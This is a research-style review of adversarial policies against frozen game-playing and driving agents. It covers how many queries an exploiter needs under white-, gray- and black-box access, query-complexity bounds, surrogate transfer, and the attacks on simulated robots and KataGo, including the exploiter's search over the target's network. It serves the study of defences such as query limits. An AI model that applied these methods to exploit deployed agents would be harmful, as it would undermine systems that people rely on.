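# How much access an exploiter needs to a black-box agent, and whether limiting queries protects it

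## What an exploiter needs from the agent it attacks

An exploiter is an agent that learns to beat one particular opponent, often without becoming good at the game in general. That opponent is the target agent, such as a Go program or a driving system, which its owner has trained, frozen and put into use. Many papers call the exploiter an adversarial policy and the target the victim. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in a given situation.

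The idea comes from adversarial machine learning, the study of how trained systems fail when someone tries to make them fail. The field is best known for adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. An exploiter, by contrast, can affect its target's input only by acting in the environment they share. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) give the example of a pedestrian, who can step into a driverless car's view but cannot add noise to its camera's pixels.

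An exploiter usually needs many encounters with the target to learn which actions will do damage. A query is any use of the target that reveals something about its behaviour. Owners of deployed agents decide, within limits, who may make queries, how many and at what price, and they can monitor the queries.

### Why a weaker player can win

In one of Gleave and colleagues' simulated contests, two humanoid robots face each other. The runner wins by crossing a line and the blocker wins by stopping it. Against the target runner, a normally trained blocker won 47% of games, while the exploiter won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground and lay in contorted positions while the runner lost control of its movements.

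The researchers then replaced the blocker's position in the runner's input with a constant, so the runner could not see its opponent. The ordinary blocker's share of wins rose to 78%, but the blind runner won 99% of games against the exploiter. So the exploiter was hardly obstructing the runner. Its posture, which the runner's network received as input, caused the network to choose bad actions.

An exploiter can beat a strong agent without being a strong player itself, because skill is not always transitive: A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that the exploiter that beats the Go program KataGo loses to amateurs. Strong game-playing agents mostly learn by playing against present or past versions of themselves, so they become good at the positions those opponents produce. A best response, the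 strategy that earns the most against one fixed opponent, can steer the game towards other positions and need not work against anyone else. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier competitive training projects that had to rotate opponents because agents overfitted to whichever one they kept meeting.

It also matters that the target's policy does not change. A human runner who kept losing to someone lying on the floor would try something else, but a frozen policy repeats the mistake for as long as it is deployed. Frozen policies are a realistic assumption. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then stop training it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

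### Why training uses up interaction

A two-player game has a transition rule T. Given the state s, the exploiter's action a and the target's action b, it yields the probabilities of the next state. Once the target's policy π is fixed, b is no longer anyone's free choice, and the two-player rule collapses into a rule for one player:

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from π(s)

The same substitution works for the reward. The result is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent acting in an environment, and the target is now part of that environment, like gravity or friction. The exploiter looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the exploiter's reward at step t and γ discounts later rewards.

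An attacker may know T completely, as everyone does in Go, and still not know T′, because T′ depends on π. Gleave and colleagues conclude that the attacker must solve a reinforcement learning problem, that is, learn by trial and error. Their exploiter received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie, so each reward required a full game against the target. The rewards are also noisy. Casper (2021) explains in *Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms of this kind typically average over thousands of steps of play before making a single adjustment.

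An attacker usually can't skip all this and simply behave strangely. In the blocking game, opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, although the same two won between 30% and 50% of the time in a simulated penalty shoot-out. Wang and colleagues suggest that exploits are likely to be hard to find against strong agents because self-play will tend to have already exposed the easy ones and trained the agent to resist them.

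An exploiter needs to play in the game, see its state, learn the result, and repeat this enough times. It doesn't need access to the target's observations, actions or rewards, according to *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), though it does have to experience what those actions lead to. Casper adds that the attacker needs the target's reward function, since it trains on the negative of that function. The reward function is obvious in a game with a winner, but an attacker targeting a trading system would have to work out what counts as harm.

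### The ladder of access

Attackers differ in how closely they can get at the target. The table orders the cases from most access to least.

| Access | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Read the target's weights and internal activity | Weights that the owner has published for download |
| Gray-box | Run the target's network on any input, without reading the weights | A Go program on the attacker's own computer |
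| Black-box | Play against the target and see the actions it takes | An opponent on an online game server |
| Observation-only | Study records of the target's play, without interacting | A file of its past games |
| None | Nothing that involves the target before the attack itself | An agent that the attacker has never met |

An experiment by Casper and colleagues in a football simulator shows how much white-box access can help an exploiter. They trained four kinds of exploiter against each of 20 targets. The black-box kind saw only the pitch. The other three also received information from the target at every timestep: its action probabilities and its estimate of how well it was doing, the activations of its last hidden layer, or all of these. Both kinds that received the activations played as well after 5 million timesteps as the black-box kind did after 50 million. The exploiters took the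 extra numbers as input and made no sophisticated use of the target's weights. They also needed these numbers during matches, so an attacker would have to run a copy of the target alongside the real one. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box methods favour defenders on the whole, because an owner can always look inside its own agent and most attackers cannot.

With gray-box access, the attacker can query the target on positions that have never come up and plan against its real replies. The table uses the definition from Wang and colleagues, who chose to limit themselves to this access even though KataGo's weights are public. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has it. Encrypting the weights inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of the processor, hides the parameters but still lets the attacker query as often as the hardware allows. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) describes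 this case in its review of attacks on image classifiers.

On a game server, an exploiter sees only the agent's moves, and only in positions that the two players have reached. An exploiter that can only observe the agent has no influence over the situations it faces. Casper uses the example of an autonomous vehicle. Experiments on a physical car are expensive and recordings of ordinary driving may be plentiful, but no recording shows what the car would have done if the driver in front had braked.

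An attacker with little or no access to the target therefore works on a surrogate, a model that it owns and trains against in place of the target. The surrogate may be an imitation fitted to the target's recorded behaviour, or a similar system from somewhere else. Using an exploit developed on a surrogate against the target is called transfer. An attacker with no access at all can only rely on transfer, and cannot find out whether it works until the attack itself. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author who must get past a victim's filter without ever having been able to submit a file to it.

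The labels in the table are less standard than they look. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, uses "gray-box" for everything between full and minimal knowledge, including an attacker who knows the parameters but not the training data. "Black-box" is worse, and four papers that use the word land on four different rungs:

- Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, start from an attacker who can submit any image and receive the probability of every class, which is gray-box access in the table's terms.
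- Gleave and colleagues mean the actions of a target in play.
- *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019) assumes recorded episodes and no access to the training environment.
- In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) the attacker develops the attack on separately trained policies, without querying the target, but in one variant knows its architecture, training algorithm and training environment.

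### What counts as one query

Different papers count queries in very different units. A single pass through the network on a chosen position can return a probability for every available move. A move in a live game returns one action, drawn from those probabilities, in whatever position the game has reached. A complete game gives many such moves and a result. An observed game may contain just as many moves, but the attacker chose none of them, and if the opponent played sensibly, the record will seldom include the odd positions an exploiter is looking for.

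Counting in timesteps rather than matches can change a headline number by a factor of thousands. A match in the football simulator lasts 3,000 timesteps, according to Casper, so 50 million timesteps are about 17,000 matches. Theorists worry little about the difference. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, notes that one sample of ordinary play corresponds to H single-step samples, where H is the length of an episode, and treats the discrepancy as minor. That is reasonable when studying how difficulty scales, but a factor of H matters a great deal to an attacker who pays for each move and plays episodes of 3,000 steps.

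Two games can require different amounts of computing. Wang and colleagues' strongest exploiter trained on 1.01 million games, under 2% of the number used to train KataGo, but used 14% as much computing. Late in training, the target searched far more positions before each move, so each game took more computing. The game count also excludes the evaluations of KataGo's network that the exploiter made while planning its own moves.

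An attack may need few queries because its algorithm is good or because the attacker started with more knowledge or resources, which a query count doesn't include. Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and found papers that compared new methods with older ones designed for attackers with less knowledge. When they gave one of the older methods the same surrogate models as the newer one, the newer method's claimed advantage disappeared.

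### What an owner can ration

An agent's owner can limit how many queries an exploiter makes, what information each one returns, and how freely the exploiter chooses the situations in which the agent has to act.

Most obviously, an exploiter needs enough queries. Its query budget is the number of queries it can make before somebody stops it or the attack is no longer profitable, and prices, rate limits and fear of suspicion all reduce it. Prices can be low. Ilyas and colleagues cite an image-screening service that charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so an attack of a million queries would cost about $2,400.

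The same paper shows that an attack can need far more queries when each one returns less information. To make an image classifier assign a picture to a randomly chosen class, the median successful attack took 11,550 queries when the attacker saw the probabilities of all classes, 49,624 with only the top class and its score, and 2.7 million with only the label. At the screening service's rate, those attacks would cost roughly $28, $119 and $6,500. The gap depends on the algorithms as well as the information. Suya and colleagues built the best attack yet for attackers who see scores for the top few classes, but it did worse than existing label-only attacks, which researchers had worked on more. An attacker who sees scores can always ignore them, so the extra information can't be why the new attack did worse. The owner of a game-playing agent also has less to withhold than the owner of a classifier,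 because the owner can hide probabilities and win estimates but has to reveal the agent's moves.

Reinforcement learning theorists pay more attention than security writers to the freedom to choose the situation. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes between learners that must play every episode from the start, learners that may also return to states they have already visited, and learners that may query any state and action. These distinctions also apply to an exploiter, because a fixed target is part of its environment. A server that offers only whole games allows only the most restricted kind of access, while a server that lets players take back moves also lets the exploiter return to earlier states. An attacker who knows the rules and can put any position to a local copy of the target can sample T′ at any state and action.

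Being able to return to earlier states mainly saves the learner the time it would spend reaching the useful ones. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) attributes this saving to the learner's ability to start collecting data directly from the states about which it is most uncertain. Querying arbitrary states is more powerful in theory, but the learner must know which states are possible, which is easy for a Go board and hard for the joints of a robot arm or a frame of video. The benefit of returning to earlier states is also better established in theory for simple models than for large networks. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that existing techniques had yet to make real use of such returns beyond the linear case.

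Casper calls limiting query access a very simple defensive measure, and expects it to stop the brute-force attacks of earlier work, which train for many millions of timesteps. His thesis therefore aims to build exploiters that need few queries or none, and also ones that are hard to detect. How quickly does an attack become harder as the attacker's access shrinks from the agent's weights, to live play against it, to records of its play, to nothing? And can an owner protect the agent by limiting access, when the attacker may have a surrogate to practise on and every limit also affects the people the agent serves?

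## What theory says about the number of queries

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and here the exploiter wins if the sides match. Suppose the target shows heads with probability 0.5 + d. The exploiter can then win each round with probability 0.5 + d by always showing heads. But it first has to learn which side the target favours, and it can only do so by watching rounds, each of which is a query that returns one move.

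Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, bounds how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its true value. After n rounds, the observed share of heads is off by d or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nd²). Setting this equal to a tolerable error probability a and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/a) / (2d²)

With a = 0.05, about 740 rounds are enough for d = 0.05 and about 18,400 for d = 0.01, so a weakness one-fifth the size takes 25 times as many rounds to find. The formula is conservative. An exploiter that only wants to know which side is favoured, and accepts a 5% risk of getting it wrong, needs roughly 270 rounds for d = 0.05 and 6,800 for d = 0.01, which is still a factor of 25. Poker requires even larger samples, because the payoff of a hand varies far more than that of a coin toss.

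Even a small fee affects the two cases very differently. Suppose the owner charges 1% of the stake per round. The exploiter can break even while it watches by tossing a fair coin, so the fee is its only cost. Finding a bias of 0.05 costs about 7 stakes, which the exploiter wins back in about 80 rounds. Finding a bias of 0.01 costs about 184 stakes, which take another 18,400 rounds to win back. The exploiter also doesn't know d beforehand, so it can't tell which case it is in, or whether there is any bias to find.

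### A fixed target without memory

Most games present the exploiter with many situations instead of one coin. A fixed target is part of the exploiter's environment, so finding a best response is an ordinary single-agent learning problem. As Bai, Jin and Yu (2020) point out in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, this holds only if the target's policy is Markov, meaning that it chooses each move from the current state alone.

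For problems of this kind, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner can come within ε of the best possible expected reward after about

SAH³ / ε²

episodes, leaving out logarithmic factors. An episode here is one whole game against the target. S is the number of states, A the number of actions open to the exploiter and H the number of steps in a game. Each step pays between 0 and 1, so a game can pay up to H, and ε is on that same scale.

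No algorithm can improve on this order in the worst case. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* by constructing a game that is as hard as possible to learn, and their construction shows where the factors come from. The learner chooses how long to wait, then follows a branching path to one of many end states and takes one action there. One combination of moment, end state and action leads to a good outcome slightly more than half the time, while all the others do so exactly half the time.

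The learner in effect faces about HSA coins, one of which is biased. The good outcome is worth about H points, so a gain of ε points corresponds to a bias of only ε/H, and by the matching-pennies calculation each coin takes about H²/ε² tosses. Each game allows one toss, so the learner needs about H³SA/ε² games. If the environment, including the target, behaves the same way at every step, there are only about SA coins, and the lower bound falls to about H²SA/ε² games.

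A game that ends in a win or a loss gives a total reward of at most one point, so it takes less play to learn. Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound that shrinks with the best attainable total, and when that total is at most one, the bound has H² in place of H³. For an exploiter to come within 5 percentage points of the best possible win rate in a small game with 1,000 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, SAH²/ε² is 800 million games, before constants and logarithms. The hard game with a one-point reward would still take on the order of SAH/ε², or 40 million games.

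Zhang and colleagues' bound holds for any number of games, which matters to an attacker who can play only a limited number. An earlier algorithm reached the same rate only once the number of games exceeded about S³AH³, which is 40 trillion in the small game above.

Randomness accounts for much of the number of queries needed. A further result in the same paper implies that the number of games grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε² when the environment is nearly deterministic. In a game without dice, an exploiter needs to see the target's response to a position only once if the target always plays the same move there, but many times if the target randomises, as in matching pennies.

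### Targets that remember or change

Bai and colleagues prove that without the Markov condition, finding a best response to a fixed opponent with memory can become computationally hard, even when each player has only two actions.

In one example, the target plays a random bit on each move and counts the 1s at certain secret positions. Its last move shows whether that count is odd or even, but is sometimes wrong. At each move the exploiter chooses whether to add the current bit to its own count, and it wins if its count agrees with the target's last move. The best response is to include exactly the bits at the secret positions. Finding those positions is a problem called learning parity with noise. Cryptographers believe that no fast method exists for solving it, and they have designed encryption schemes that rely on this.

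The obstacle here is computing time. Suppose there are 100 bits and the last move is wrong 10% of the time. The right set of positions then agrees with the last move in 90% of games, and every wrong set agrees in 50%. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets at once shows that about 900 games are enough to identify the right one, so a limit of 1,000 games would not protect this target. However, checking the sets one by one would take around 10³⁰ tests.

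An exploiter may also need more games if the target has memory. For example, a target could lose on purpose after one exact sequence of moves by the exploiter and otherwise play perfectly. With two actions at each of H steps, there are 2^H possible sequences, and the exploiter can't tell before the end of a game whether it is on the right track. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) prove a general result of this kind in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*. Against a certain fixed opponent with memory, in a game with few states and actions, a learner that sees only the opponent's actions keeps falling short by a constant amount per game until it has played on the order of 2^H games, or about a billion when H = 30.

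Liu and colleagues then consider an opponent without memory that draws one of H Markov policies at random before each game. A learner that sees only actions can again need on the order of 2^H games before its average shortfall drops much below 1/H.

The result changes if the learner sees the opponent's policy after each game, because it can then work out how every strategy it might have used would have done, not just the one it tried. After about H⁴S²A/ε² games, its average result is within ε of that of the best fixed Markov policy, even if the opponent has memory and changes its policy at will. Competing with the best exploiter that has memory can still take 2^H games when the opponent draws from a very large set of policies. Even if the learner knows the rules, sees each policy after the game and knows the short list from which the opponent draws, there is still no fast algorithm that does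 well in general unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false.

An opponent may also react to what the exploiter did in previous games. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, sort opponents by how many of the exploiter's past strategies affect their play and by whether they respond the same way over time. An opponent with unlimited memory can make the exploiter fall short by a constant amount per game forever, for example by punishing it in every later game for its first strategy. If the opponent's policy never changes and doesn't depend on the exploiter's strategies, the exploiter faces an ordinary single-agent problem.

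The low bound on queries therefore applies to a deployed agent only if the agent meets three conditions, each of which its owner can change.

| Assumption | How a deployed agent can break it | Worst-case result |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is the same in every game | The owner draws one of several versions at random | On the order of 2^H games (Liu and colleagues) |
| Each move depends only on the current state | The agent's moves depend on earlier moves in the game | On the order of 2^H games (Liu and colleagues), or few games but very long computation (Bai and colleagues) |
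| The agent doesn't react to the exploiter's earlier games | The owner keeps training it, or it keeps notes on its opponents | The exploiter may never catch up (Nguyen-Tang and Arora) |

A frozen agent meets the condition on changing between games but may not meet the one on memory, so freezing an agent doesn't by itself make it easy to exploit in theory. If the target uses only the last few moves, the attacker can include those moves in the state, which makes the problem Markov again but adds states. With 5 possible moves per turn, including the last 4 moves multiplies the number of states by up to 625. An agent that takes its whole history as input has no short window of moves to include.

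The exploiter also has to see whatever the target acts on. In poker, the exploiter can't see the target's cards, so its state is everything it has seen so far in the hand, and there are far more such states.

The hardness results concern worst-case opponents, such as an agent that loses only to one exact sequence of moves. Such an agent looks more like a deliberately planted trapdoor than an accident of training. An owner who rotates between a few models could not count on an exploiter needing exponentially many queries either, since the same exploit may beat all of them.

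### Starting from chosen positions

So far the exploiter has had to play every game from the beginning. With a local copy of the target, it can instead sample any state and action. Theorists call this kind of access a generative model.

According to Zhang and colleagues, this freedom doesn't improve the order of the bound on samples when the learner treats every state separately. Both kinds of learner need about SAH⁴/ε² single moves in the worst case. A learner with this freedom can skip the moves that lead to an interesting position, but it still has to sample noisy outcomes many times.

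The case for restarts is stronger when there are too many states to visit and the learner has to generalise from some to others. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* studies a learner that can return to any state it has already seen. The learner starts with a set of candidate value functions, which estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring in each state. In a correct candidate, the value of an action must equal the immediate reward plus the average value of the states that follow. A single visit shows only one of those following states, so a mismatch may mean that the candidate is wrong or just that this state was better or worse than average. By going back and repeating the same action, the learner can average out this chance variation. Against a target agent, this means giving it the same position several times and seeing how its replies vary.

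With such restarts, the learner needs on the order of H⁵C² log|Q|/ε⁴ samples, where |Q| is the number of candidates. This bound does not depend directly on the number of states. C measures how well one fixed distribution of situations can cover everything any policy might reach, and it can be small even when the states are video frames, if only a few underlying situations generate them. The number of samples grows quickly as ε shrinks, and at ε = 0.05 the 1/ε⁴ factor alone is 160,000.

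Earlier methods without restarts needed much stronger assumptions about the candidates. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin suspect that no method without restarts can succeed under their weaker assumptions, but they have not proved it. Their algorithm also needs too much computation to be practical, and their more efficient version needs stronger assumptions.

Some practical evidence suggests that restarts help. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* cites Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to earlier states and did much better on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge than the best agents trained by ordinary play. In the theory, the learned policies run without restarts, so an attacker could practise with take-backs on a copy or a permissive server and then play a normal game against the real target. If the target has memory, a take-back must restore that memory as well as the position.

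### When the attacker can list the candidates

All of these bounds assume that the exploiter starts with no knowledge of the target's policy. If it knows that the target is one of a limited number of deterministic policies, a few queries may be enough. The exploiter can then use a halving algorithm. Before each move, it works out what every remaining candidate would do and predicts the most common move. It then sees the real move and discards every candidate that would have moved differently. Whenever its prediction is wrong, it discards at least half of the candidates, so with N candidates it can make at most log₂ N wrong predictions, or 9 for a thousand candidates and 19 for a million.

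The bound limits the number of mistakes, not the number of rounds. This suits an exploiter, because it can normally win the rounds it predicts correctly. It also means the remaining candidates may still disagree about situations that have never come up.

*Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) applies this method to an exploiter that sees its opponent's moves but doesn't know the rules or even whether it has won. Each candidate now pairs a strategy with a table of wins, ties and losses. With n actions there are about 3^(n²) possible tables, so the number of mistakes is at most on the order of n² plus the logarithm of the number of strategies. For n = 3, the tables add about 14 mistakes. Computation is again the main difficulty, since with 10 actions the exploiter would have to take a vote among at least 3¹⁰⁰ candidates in every round.

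Knowing the opponent's particular strategy can also make the computation trivial. One opponent in the paper always plays a move that would have beaten the exploiter's previous move. The exploiter tries each of its n actions once, notes the replies, and wins every round after the first n + 1. In rock-paper-scissors, it wins every round after the fourth.

An exploiter that can predict its target may still not know how to beat it. An opponent that never changes its move is perfectly predictable, but an exploiter that sees no payoffs can't learn what beats that move. Blum and Dutz also describe two opponents that look identical: one plays the best reply to the exploiter's last move in rock-paper-scissors, and the other plays the worst reply in a version with wins and losses reversed, so a move that beats one loses to the other. An exploiter that knows the rules and the payoffs has neither problem.

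For a deployed agent, the candidates might be the public models the service could be running on. If there are 20 of them and the target is an unmodified, deterministic copy of one, the exploiter makes at most 4 wrong predictions. If the target randomises, one unexpected move no longer rules out a candidate. When the candidates differ by at least g in how often they make some move, the exploiter has to estimate that frequency to within g/2, and Hoeffding's formula applies again. If the owner has altered the model, the true policy may not be on the list, in which case the exploiter has only a surrogate.

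### How much a surrogate's errors matter

An exploit that works on an imitation may fail on the target if the two choose different moves. Total variation distance measures how much they differ in a given state. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of moves. If the target goes left 70% of the time and the imitation goes left 60% of the time, and both otherwise go right, the distance is 0.1.

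Suppose that the distance is at most e in every state the exploiter reaches, and that the target makes H moves in a game. Now imagine the exploiter playing the target and the imitation side by side, with the exploiter, the rules and both opponents drawing on shared random numbers. One can pair the opponents' random choices so that they differ with probability at most e at each move. As long as they have never differed, the two games are in the same position and the same reasoning applies to the next move. The chance that the games ever separate is therefore at most e + e + … + e, or He. If they don't separate, they have the same winner, and so

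|win rate against target − win rate against imitation| ≤ He

With H = 100 and e = 0.002, the limit is 0.2, so an exploiter that wins 90% of games against the imitation will win at least 70% against the target. At e = 0.01 the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing, although the slightly sharper expression 1 − (1 − e)^H still gives 0.63. An attacker who wants a guarantee in a long game therefore needs a very accurate imitation.

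The condition on the states is easy to overlook. An imitation's accuracy on ordinary games is a poor guide to e in the odd positions an exploiter creates. Training makes this worse because the exploiter learns to reach positions where the imitation loses, including some the agent itself would handle correctly.

In another respect, the bound is too pessimistic about the exploiter's chances, because it treats every move on which the imitation and the target differ as if it decided the game. A crude imitation that shares the target's blind spot can still produce an exploit that works against the target.

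An attacker with even a little access can also test a finished exploiter on the target. By Hoeffding's formula, about 185 games are enough to measure its win rate to within 10 percentage points, with a 5% chance of error, while training may take millions of games. A limit of a few hundred games could therefore prevent an attacker from training on the target but still let it check an exploit developed elsewhere.

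### What worst-case bounds leave open

A lower bound means that every algorithm needs at least that many queries on some game of a given size. A particular trained agent may be much easier to beat. Go has around 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so a bound that grows with S requires far more games than anyone could play, yet the exploiter that beat KataGo trained on about a million. Zhang and colleagues remark that algorithms often do much better in practice than their worst-case guarantees suggest. Neural networks generalize across similar positions, so they don't have to learn each one separately. An exploiter also doesn't need to get close to the best response if a much worse strategy wins.

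The number of games an attacker needs may depend little on the size of the game. Suppose one in every thousand strategies the attacker might try always beats the target, and the rest always lose. Trying strategies at random then finds a winner with 95% probability within about 3,000 games, however many states there are and however long the games last. If only one strategy in a billion works, random search takes about 3 billion games, but a good learning algorithm may need far fewer if it can improve on near misses.

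The theory doesn't give that fraction for any actual trained agent, just as Hoeffding's formula doesn't give d. A query limit just below SAH³/ε² therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent is safe, because the agent may have a weakness large or common enough to be found much sooner. To find out how soon, someone has to train exploiters against the agent and count the games they need.

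## Experiments in which the exploiter trains against the target itself

Most researchers who train exploiters have a copy of the target and can play against it as often as they like. Their game counts therefore come from unlimited access, and an exploiter may use fewer games when access is limited.

### Simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues attacked 11 agents in four contests between simulated robots: the blocking game, the penalty shoot-out, and sumo wrestling with either humanoid or four-legged bodies. An earlier project had trained these agents for 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps. Each exploiter started from scratch and played its target for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the target's own training. It observed its own body and the positions of the target's joints, but nothing inside the target's network.

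The exploiters learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The exploiter plays for a while, PPO makes the actions that turned out better than expected slightly more likely, and the exploiter plays again with the new policy. Gleave and colleagues collected 16,384 timesteps between updates, so each exploiter changed its policy about 1,200 times. PPO trains on each batch a few times and then discards it, because the data come from a policy the exploiter no longer uses. Discarding data is fine in a simulator, but an attacker who pays for every game would want to learn more from each one.

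The same amount of play produced very different results, and an attacker could train for the full 20 million timesteps and end up with nothing useful. The blocking exploiter won 86% of its games by lying on the ground, but a humanoid sumo wrestler loses as soon as it falls, so the sumo exploiter learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One target fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The exploiters won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two humanoid wrestlers, less often than ordinary trained opponents did, and they did poorly against the four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an exploiter does better when it controls more of the target's input. The exploiter's joint positions supply 24 of the numbers in a humanoid wrestler's input, but only 15 in the four-legged version.

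The published win rates also come from the best of five training runs with different random seeds. An attacker would have to play 100 million timesteps against each target to choose from five runs in the same way. Wu, Guo and colleagues repeated the attack on the blocking game with eight runs in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and the average win rate levelled off slightly above 50%. An ordinary blocker wins 47%, so a typical run improved on that very little. They attribute the difference between their result and the published one to the choice of starting conditions, to which this kind of training is sensitive.

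Gleave and colleagues had first tried 100 settings of the learning algorithm. If each trial ran for the full 20 million timesteps, the search took 2 billion timesteps, more than the targets' own training. But an attacker could do this search in a different game, since settings tuned only on the penalty shoot-out and humanoid sumo also worked in the blocking game.

### The same play against a live opponent

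If the robots act 50 times a second and a game lasts 500 timesteps, or 10 seconds, then 20 million timesteps are 40,000 games and 111 hours of play. If setting up each game takes another 10 seconds, one training run takes about nine days and five runs take about 46 days.

In the simulator, one run took only around eight hours on four processor cores, partly because the exploiter played eight games at once. An attacker who could do the same against a live opponent would need 28 hours instead of nine days. The time an attack takes therefore depends heavily on whether the owner limits each account separately or all accounts together.

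Shorter games would increase the number of games but not the total hours of play. The researchers chose 20 million timesteps after seeing little benefit from training longer, and an attacker content with a lower win rate could stop sooner.

### How the attack on KataGo worked

KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move (its policy) and an estimate of who will win (its value). The search looks ahead from the current position, adding possible future positions to a tree one at a time. The number of positions it examines before a move is its number of visits. Without search, KataGo plays a move from its policy and is still about as strong as a weak professional.

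Wang and colleagues trained their exploiter with gray-box access to this network, as follows:

1. The exploiter starts with a small network and random weights. This keeps to the rules of gray-box access, and it also makes the exploiter more likely to find a weakness than to become a slightly stronger KataGo.
2. It plays games against a frozen version of KataGo. It learns only from the positions where it had to move itself, since it is supposed to exploit KataGo and not to copy it.
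3. When it wins more than half of its games, it moves on to a stronger version.
4. It plans each of its moves with a tree search, in which KataGo's own network supplies KataGo's likely replies.

An exploiter with random weights loses almost every game at first, and it learns very little from results that are nearly all losses. Wang and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They used KataGo's training method, in which the network also predicts things such as which player will own each point on the board, so it can learn from games it loses. The robot exploiters, by contrast, got a single reward at the end of each game. Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum, a sequence of opponents of increasing strength.

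The curriculum for their first exploiter had six versions of KataGo, all playing without search, the earliest from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. That earliest version lost every game to a program that placed its stones at random. The final version was stronger, but a program that played random moves near the edge of the board still won 45% of its games as White against it. Such programs need no queries, although Wang and colleagues got the idea for them by watching their trained exploiter. None of them worked well once the final version searched with four or more visits.

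The first exploiter trained on about 91,800 games and won 99.9% of its games against the final version of KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. After the researchers changed KataGo so that it could no longer pass too early, the exploiter lost all 1,000 games against it.

They then ran the procedure again with a curriculum of 28 stages. The first 11 used KataGo networks without search, starting with a very early one no bigger than the exploiter's and ending with the final one. The other 17 raised the final network's search from 2 visits to 131,072. After 1.01 million games, the new exploiter had learned to lure the target into forming a ring of stones and then capture the ring. This cyclic exploiter won all 1,048 games against the target without search and 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits. With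 the early-passing rule switched off again, it won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits. A version from earlier in training, which had used 7.6% as much computing as KataGo's own training, won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

Few attackers could follow this curriculum against a private agent. KataGo's developers publish the network from every stage of its training, and anyone who runs the program can set its search as low as they like. A company that offers only its finished agent provides neither earlier versions nor control over search. An attacker also can't train only on old versions, because each version has its own weaknesses. As the passing exploiter trained against the final network, its win rate against the version it had started with fell to about 22%.

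Playing that many games on a public server would also be hard. The cyclic exploiter played a little over 2,300 games in a month on the Go server KGS, against any opponent who wanted to play. At that rate, it would take more than three years to play the games needed to train the passing exploiter, and about 37 years for the cyclic exploiter.

Wang and colleagues also describe work by Timbers and colleagues, whose exploiter used the target's policy in its search in much the same way. The target was a private replica of AlphaZero, another program that learned Go by playing against itself. The exploiter won 90% of games when the replica didn't search and 65% when the replica searched with 800 visits.

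### How many evaluations one move takes

Most of the queries in the KataGo attack come from the exploiter's planning. In an ordinary tree search, a program starts at the current position and repeatedly walks down the tree until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. When it is the program's own turn at a position x, it follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N(x) − 1) / (1 + N(c))

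V(c) is the average estimated value of the positions examined after c, p(c) is the probability that the program's own policy gives to c, and N is the number of positions examined from a given point onwards. The constant α sets how much weight the search gives to moves it has hardly explored. An ordinary program models its opponent as a copy of itself with the opposite goal. This assumption would be wrong for an exploiter, whose opponent is very different from it.

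Wang and colleagues therefore changed how the exploiter's search handles the target's turns. In the sampling variant, A-MCTS-S, the search draws a move at random from the target's policy. This models the target perfectly if the target plays without search, but underestimates it if it searches. In the recursive variant, A-MCTS-R, the exploiter runs the target's whole search every time its own search reaches the target's turn. This makes the model exact, apart from randomness in the search, but multiplies the computation by the number of visits the target uses.

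The exploiter used 600 visits per move. Each visit adds one position to the tree, and the program stores the network's output so that it never evaluates the same position twice. A-MCTS-S therefore needs at most 600 evaluations of the target's network per move, or about 300 if it is the target's turn in half of the positions. For A-MCTS-R, the limit in the table is 600 times the target's number of visits.

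| How the exploiter plans | Target's own search | Evaluations of the target per exploiter move |
|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead, live play only | Any | None, but it sees one reply |
| A-MCTS-S | Any | Up to 600 |
| A-MCTS-R | 8 visits | Up to 4,800 |
| A-MCTS-R | 128 visits | Up to 76,800 |
| A-MCTS-R | 4,096 visits | Up to about 2.5 million |

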